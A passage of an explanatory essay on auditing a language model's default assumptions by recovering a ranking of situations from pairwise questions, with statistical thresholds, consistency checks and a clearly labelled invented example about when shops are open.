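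There were only 30 answers per condition, and location does not fully explain the results. If it did, the rates should have been similar once both patients were in the United States, but they were 40% in English and 97% in Chinese. The English answers might also be insensitive to any location. Naming a different country in the English prompt would test this. If that changed the advice while naming the United States did not, the case for an American default would be much stronger.

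## Recovering a model's defaults from its answers

An auditor who has found several defaults still has to work out how they fit together. If a model's answers satisfy the seven rules for default conclusions, they can be derived from a ranking of situations from most to least normal, and the auditor can recover that ranking by questioning the model. No published study appears to have done this with a language model, so the example audit below is invented, including all the model's answers.

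The auditor suspects that the model has three defaults about when shops are open: shops are normally open, shops are normally closed on public holidays, and petrol-station shops are normally open even then. The prompts must not state any of these, because the auditor is looking for tacit defaults. The three atoms "it is a public holiday", "it is a petrol-station shop" and "it is open" can each be true or false, which gives eight situations.

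### Comparing situations two at a time

Each question describes two of the eight situations and asks which one the model would conclude:

*Exactly one of these is true. Either an ordinary shop is closed on a public holiday, or a petrol-station shop is open on a public holiday. Would you conclude that it is the first, conclude that it is the second, or say that you can't tell?*

In a ranked model, the premise of this question is true in only two situations, and the default conclusion is whichever situation is on the lower level. If both are on the same level, neither follows, so the right answer is "can't tell". Lehmann and Magidor order any two sentences the same way, placing A before B if A ∨ B ▷ A holds and A ∨ B ▷ B does not.

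Eight situations form 8 × 7 / 2 = 28 pairs. Suppose the model reaches a conclusion on 23 of them and can't tell on the other five. The table shows how many comparisons each situation loses.

| Situation | Day | Shop | Open? | Comparisons lost | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ordinary | ordinary | yes | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | ordinary | petrol station | yes | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | ordinary | ordinary | no | 2 | 1 |
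| 4 | public holiday | ordinary | no | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | ordinary | petrol station | no | 4 | 2 |
| 6 | public holiday | petrol station | yes | 4 | 2 |
| 7 | public holiday | ordinary | yes | 4 | 2 |
| 8 | public holiday | petrol station | no | 7 | 3 |

When a ranking fits, each situation loses to exactly those on lower levels, so situations with the same number of losses share a level. All three suspected defaults hold in this ranking. For example, the most normal situation on public holidays is number 4, in which the shop is closed.

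The ranking also contains a default that the auditor did not suspect. The most normal situations with a closed shop are 3 and 4, so a closed shop is normally not a petrol-station shop. This doesn't follow from the three suspected defaults, because their rational closure puts situation 5, a petrol-station shop that is closed on an ordinary day, on level 1 with 3 and 4. Situation 5 is on that level because it violates only "shops are normally open".

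Eight situations can be ranked in 545,835 ways, counting ties, and the 28 questions, one for each pair, are more than enough to identify the right ranking. Each question has three possible answers, so 12 questions can distinguish at most 3¹² = 531,441 rankings, and at least 13 are needed in the worst case. An auditor who inserts the situations into the ranking one at a time, halving the list with each question, never needs more than 17. But with this method the auditor accepts each answer without checking it against the others. The 28 answers can form about 23 trillion patterns, of which only one in 42 million fits a ranking, so asking all 28 questions is also a strict test of whether the model has a ranking at all.

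### Deciding what counts as an answer

A model's answers vary from sample to sample, so the auditor has to base each verdict on many of them. If 18 of 20 samples favour situation 4 over situation 6, the estimated share is 0.9, with a 95% interval from about 0.70 to 0.97. These limits come from Wilson's formula, in which p is the observed share, n is the number of samples and z is 1.96:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

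The simpler formula, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), is unreliable for small samples and gives an upper limit of 1.03 here, though a share can't exceed 1. The whole interval lies above one half, so the samples show that the model favours situation 4, but not that it does so more than 80% of the time.

For a single question, 15 of 20 would be enough, with an interval from 0.53 to 0.89. But errors accumulate over many questions. If the model chose at random between the two situations, at least 15 samples would agree about 4% of the time, and in 28 such questions the chance of at least one false verdict would be about 69%. Requiring 17 of 20 reduces that chance to about 7%. The auditor could therefore adopt these rules before asking anything:

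- **Yes:** at least 17 of 20 samples reach the conclusion.
- **No:** at least 17 reach the opposite conclusion.
- **Undecided:** at least 17 say "can't tell", or a larger sample splits about evenly. If 40 samples split 20 to 20, the interval for each side is 0.35 to 0.65.
- **Unresolved:** anything else. The auditor needs more samples.

An auditor should record a split of 13 to 7 as "unresolved" rather than "undecided", because it is too uncertain to establish a preference but is not evidence of a tie either. Recording it as a tie could make a consistent model look inconsistent.

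Twenty samples of one wording don't show how the model would answer other wordings, and Kirkpatrick and Sterken found that models' performance varied widely with the style of prompting. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) used a good design for this in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. They asked about each pair in four wordings and in both orders, with randomly assigned labels for the two options. With 20 samples for each combination, the shop audit would need 28 pairs × 8 combinations × 20 samples = 4,480 short answers. The auditor could accept a verdict if at least seven of the eight combinations produce it and none produces the opposite. Chawla and colleagues forced a choice, but the auditor has to allow "can't tell", since otherwise no situations could be tied.

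The wording of the question also matters. If asked which situation is *likelier*, a model may choose based on a slight difference in frequency, so the ranking will have hardly any ties. Asking what the model would *conclude* sets a higher bar. Questions like "Is it true that if a shop has a green door, it is open?" are best avoided, since a model might say no only because doors have nothing to do with opening hours. *If Probable, Then Acceptable?*, a 2025 paper on how models judge conditionals, found that these judgments depend on how relevant the first part is to the second as well as on probability.

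### When no ranking fits

The verdicts on any three situations provide a check. In the table, "x over y" means the model concludes x when either x or y must be true.

| Verdicts on situations x, y and z | Does a ranking fit? | Rules broken |
|---|---|---|
| x over y, y over z, x over z | yes | none |
| x and y tied, y and z tied, x over z | no | rational monotony |
| x over y, y over z, x and z tied | no | at least one of the first six |
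| x over y, y over z, z over x | no | at least one of the first six |

Three verdicts can combine in 27 ways, of which 13 fit a ranking. Another six have the form of the second row. They fit an order in which some situations are incomparable, so the model may have no settled view on how y compares with the others. The remaining eight, including the two possible cycles, fit neither a ranking nor an order of this kind.

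Huang, Sun and Yang (2026), in *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs*, also treat cycles and ties that are not transitive as contradictions. They use a language model to compare the outputs of other models, reword each prompt several times, and discard the versions that produce too many cycles before computing a ranking. Discarding these versions makes sense for a leaderboard, which needs a ranking, but in an audit it would remove the evidence that no ranking fits.

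If the questions force a choice, so that there are no ties, the number of cycles gives a simple score. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, use the coefficient of consistency, which compares the number of three-way cycles T with the largest possible number. For eight items the largest number is 20, so the coefficient is

1 − T/20

One cycle gives 0.95. Random choices would produce 14 cycles on average, for a coefficient of 0.3.

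A high coefficient doesn't show that a ranking is stable, because a model could follow a different ranking in each run and still be perfectly consistent within each one. Pokharel and colleagues therefore compared rankings across repeated runs. They had three models set priorities among homeless households and among emergency patients. Llama was always the most consistent within a run, while Qwen's rankings were the most stable between runs. The auditor of the shop defaults should also repeat the whole set of questions and compare the two rankings.

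Cycles are fairly common when models judge the quality of texts. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a study of answers to open-ended questions, found rates of transitivity violations ranging from 4.7% for GPT-4o to 15.3% for Gemini 2.5. These rates depend on which triples are counted because, as the study points out, a triple cannot form a cycle if one answer beats both of the others.

Cycles in a model's comparisons may not be noise. Chawla and colleagues asked seven open-weight models to compare jokes, people in moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. In nearly all cases, a single ordering with random noise could not explain the inconsistencies, even when they held the wording and the order of the options fixed. A mixture of several orderings often predicted the choices better, though for Gemma 4 31B one ordering was enough in three of the four tasks.

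A mixture of rankings can create a cycle. For example, a model might answer a third of the time from each of three rankings: x, y, z; y, z, x; and z, x, y. Two of the three rankings put x before y, two put y before z, and two put z before x. The model therefore gives each of these answers two thirds of the time, and together they form a cycle.

A fixed mixture of rankings can't produce such a cycle with all three shares above two thirds, because each ranking can satisfy at most two of the three comparisons, so the shares add up to at most 2. If every observed share is clearly above two thirds, the auditor can therefore rule out a fixed mixture. A result of 18 out of 20 on each comparison is just enough, since its interval starts at 0.70. It is then more likely that the model judges a situation differently depending on which alternative the prompt mentions.

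### Replacing odd questions with ordinary ones

Few users would ask a question of the form "exactly one of these is true", and a model may answer it badly for reasons unrelated to its defaults. In 12 of the 28 pairs, the two situations differ in only one atom, so the auditor can ask about them in plain language. For example, situations 4 and 7 both involve an ordinary shop on a public holiday and differ only in whether it is open. The auditor can compare them by asking, "It is a public holiday, and the shop is not at a petrol station. Is it open?"

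Since the two versions are logically equivalent, they should get the same answer. An auditor can ask about all 12 pairs both ways. If the answers often differ, the auditor can't trust the answers for the other 16 pairs, which have no plain version.

In the shop example, the answers to the 12 plain questions show that situations 1 and 2 are tied, as are 3 and 4, and 6 and 7. They also fix the order of these groups and put situation 8 last. They leave open only whether situation 5 is more normal than 6 and 7, less normal, or equally normal.

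Three different rankings therefore give the same answers to every plain question the auditor has asked, and they would do so for any other question whose premise is a simple list of facts, such as "it is a petrol-station shop". They differ only on premises such as "either a petrol-station shop is closed on an ordinary day or it is open on a public holiday". An auditor who wants to predict answers to normal prompts doesn't need to choose between them. If the model had answered differently, the 12 questions might have left a more important comparison open, such as the one between situations 4 and 6.

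*The Complexity of Learning of Acyclic Conditional Preference Networks* (Alanazi, Mouhoub and Zilles, 2018) studies how to learn a user's preferences from pairs of this kind, in which two objects differ in one attribute. It proves that its algorithms need close to the fewest possible questions. The networks represent preferences rather than expectations, but the method might help with topics that have too many atoms for a full set of comparisons.

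### Turning the rules into prompts

The auditor can also test individual rules without recovering a ranking. Each test in the table starts from a case where the prompt mentions only "a shop" and the model has answered that the shop is open.

| Rule | Second question and answer | Third question | Answers that break the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious monotony | A shop. Is it an ordinary day? *Yes.* | A shop on an ordinary day. Is it open? | no, undecided |
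| Rational monotony | A shop. Is it at a petrol station? *Undecided.* | A petrol-station shop. Is it open? | no, undecided |
| And | A shop. Is it an ordinary day? *Yes.* | A shop. Is it an ordinary day and is the shop open? | no, undecided |

The first two tests have the same structure, and the second answer determines which rule applies. If the model expects the opposite of the added fact, neither rule constrains the third answer. If the verdict on any of the questions is unresolved, the test has no result.

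The auditor should ask each question in a new conversation, because a model that can see its earlier answers may just repeat them. A model can also fail the test for the And rule without reasoning badly if it applies a probability threshold to each answer.

Rational monotony has a less obvious consequence when a default has an exception. For example, a model may conclude that a shop is closed when told only that it is a public holiday, but that the shop is open when also told that it is at a petrol station. Rational monotony then requires the model to conclude from the public holiday alone that the shop is *not* at a petrol station. Many people would say they can't tell, and a model that gave the same answer would break the rule, even though each of its three answers seems sensible.

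### Testing the ranking on new questions

A ranking that merely summarises the answers used to build it may not predict any others. The plain questions used so far state two of the atoms and ask about the third. Another 15 questions state one atom or none, and the ranking predicts an answer to each:

| What the prompt states | Is it open? | Is it a public holiday? | Is it a petrol-station shop? |
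|---|---|---|---|
| A shop | yes | no | undecided |
| A shop on a public holiday | no | – | no |
| A shop on an ordinary day | yes | – | undecided |
| A petrol-station shop | yes | no | – |
| A shop that is not at a petrol station | yes | no | – |
| A shop that is open | – | no | undecided |
| A shop that is closed | – | undecided | no |

Suppose the model's answers match 14 of the 15 predictions. A model that always answered "no" would match only seven, so the ranking has predicted well. The mismatch is in the second row, where the model can't tell whether a shop on a public holiday is at a petrol station. The auditor can't fix this by moving situations to other levels, because this answer and the two about opening on public holidays together violate rational monotony. The auditor should therefore report that the ranking predicts all the model's answers except this one.

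With three atoms, the auditor can ask every plain question. With ten, there are 10 × 3⁹ = 196,830 plain questions, so the auditor can test only a random sample. If the ranking correctly predicts the answers to 59 randomly chosen questions, the auditor can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than 5% of all plain questions.

### Searching for exceptions

The audit has so far covered only exceptions that the auditor thought of in advance. To look for others, the auditor can start from a prompt that supports the default, such as "a shop on an ordinary Tuesday", and add one circumstance at a time. Irrelevant additions serve as controls. *Belief Revision*, a 2024 paper on how models adapt their reasoning, likewise tests both whether a model updates a belief when it should and whether it otherwise keeps it. Invented results might look like this:

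| Added sentence | "Open" | "Closed" | "Can't tell" | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The door is green. (control) | 19 | 0 | 1 | default holds |
| The owner has a brother. (control) | 20 | 0 | 0 | default holds |
| It is raining. | 18 | 0 | 2 | default holds |
| It is three in the morning. | 1 | 18 | 1 | default reversed |
| The street has no electricity. | 2 | 1 | 17 | default removed |
| The owner is ill. | 12 | 3 | 5 | unresolved |

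If "open" had also fallen to 12 after the sentence about the green door, the result for the owner's illness would be no reason to suspect an exception.

Finding candidate exceptions is the harder problem. The auditor can ask the model when a shop would be closed, but the model may apply exceptions that it doesn't list, or list some that it doesn't apply. The auditor can get others from people who know the subject and from stories about shops, especially sentences with "but" or "although".

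Adding one circumstance at a time misses exceptions that require a combination of circumstances. A model may expect a shop to be open if the owner is ill, and also if the owner works alone, but not if both are true. Thirty circumstances form 435 pairs and 4,060 triples, so the auditor has to choose which combinations to try. Putting ten circumstances in one prompt would take fewer questions, but one could cancel another, as "petrol station" cancels "public holiday". For the same reason, it is worth repeating the search after finding each exception, to see whether it has exceptions of its own.

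Each exception the auditor adds to the ranking needs its own atom, which doubles the number of situations. Four atoms give 16 situations and 120 pairs, and ten give 1,024 situations and 523,776 pairs. The number of pairs that differ in only one atom grows more slowly, from 32 with four atoms to 5,120 with ten. A full ranking is therefore practical only for a small topic.

### Earlier work on learning from answers

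The closest existing audit extracted strict rules, not a ranking. In *Learning Horn Envelopes via Queries from Language Models*, Blum, Koudijs and colleagues (2023) had four early models of the BERT and RoBERTa families fill in the pronoun in sentences that gave a person's period of birth, continent and occupation. A learning algorithm proposed a set of rules and tested it on a batch of random descriptions. If the model's answer contradicted the rules, the algorithm revised them and tested again. It stopped when a batch revealed no errors or when it reached a limit on the number of batches.

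Blum and colleagues ran each experiment ten times and treated rules that appeared in at least seven runs as reliable. With a limit of 200 batches, five rules appeared in every run for all four models. These rules excluded male nurses and female priests, mathematicians, footballers and bankers. Repeating the runs helps guard against chance results, and the random batches serve the same purpose as the new questions in the shop audit.

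These rules are strict, so they are not defaults. A rule either excludes male nurses or does not, even though the model gave "he" a probability of 7% in one example. A rule can include an exception only as an explicit condition, as in one rule from the larger RoBERTa model that allowed male singers only if they were born before 1875. A ranking can represent "singers are normally women" together with its exceptions, and it shows which expectation takes priority when two conflict.

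In *Reconstructing an Agent's Epistemic State from Observations about its Beliefs and Non-beliefs*, Booth and Nittka (2008) studied a similar problem theoretically. An observer knows what an agent was told and has a partial record of what the agent did and did not believe afterwards. Booth and Nittka reconstruct what the agent believed at the start with a form of rational closure that also accepts information such as "did not conclude that the shop is open". Many explanations can fit the same record, so they choose the one that attributes the fewest beliefs to the agent. Some records have no explanation within their framework.

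This approach would let an auditor work from a handful of answers, but it would fill the gaps by assuming that the model has few beliefs. Given only the three suspected defaults about shops, it would put situation 5 on level 1 and miss the model's default that a closed shop is not at a petrol station. The program by Dennison and colleagues also builds this kind of minimal ranking from a list of defaults and can use it to answer further questions. It accepts only single atoms and their negations as premises, so "a petrol-station shop on a public holiday" would need its own atom.

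### What the ranking leaves out

The recovered ranking doesn't cover atoms that the auditor left out. None of the eight situations mentions the time of day, so the model may have answered throughout as if it were daytime. "Shops are normally open" would then mean only "shops are normally open during the day". The search for exceptions can uncover such assumptions, but only if someone thinks of the relevant circumstance.

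The levels also only rank the situations. Situation 5 could be far less normal than situation 4, or just enough less normal for 17 of 20 samples to favour situation 4. Equal levels don't imply equal probabilities either, because the model may answer "can't tell" when the difference is moderate but too small for it to draw a conclusion.

Finally, the ranking may hold only in the context where the auditor recovered it. The audit of legal and institutional defaults found a link between the user's language and the country a chatbot assumed, and shops close at different times in different countries. The auditor can recover a ranking in each language and count the pairs on which the rankings differ. If the country explains the differences, adding it as an atom will combine the rankings into one. Other influences, such as the earlier part of a long conversation, are too varied to list as atoms,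 so the auditor can only repeat some of the questions in realistic conversations and check whether the answers change.
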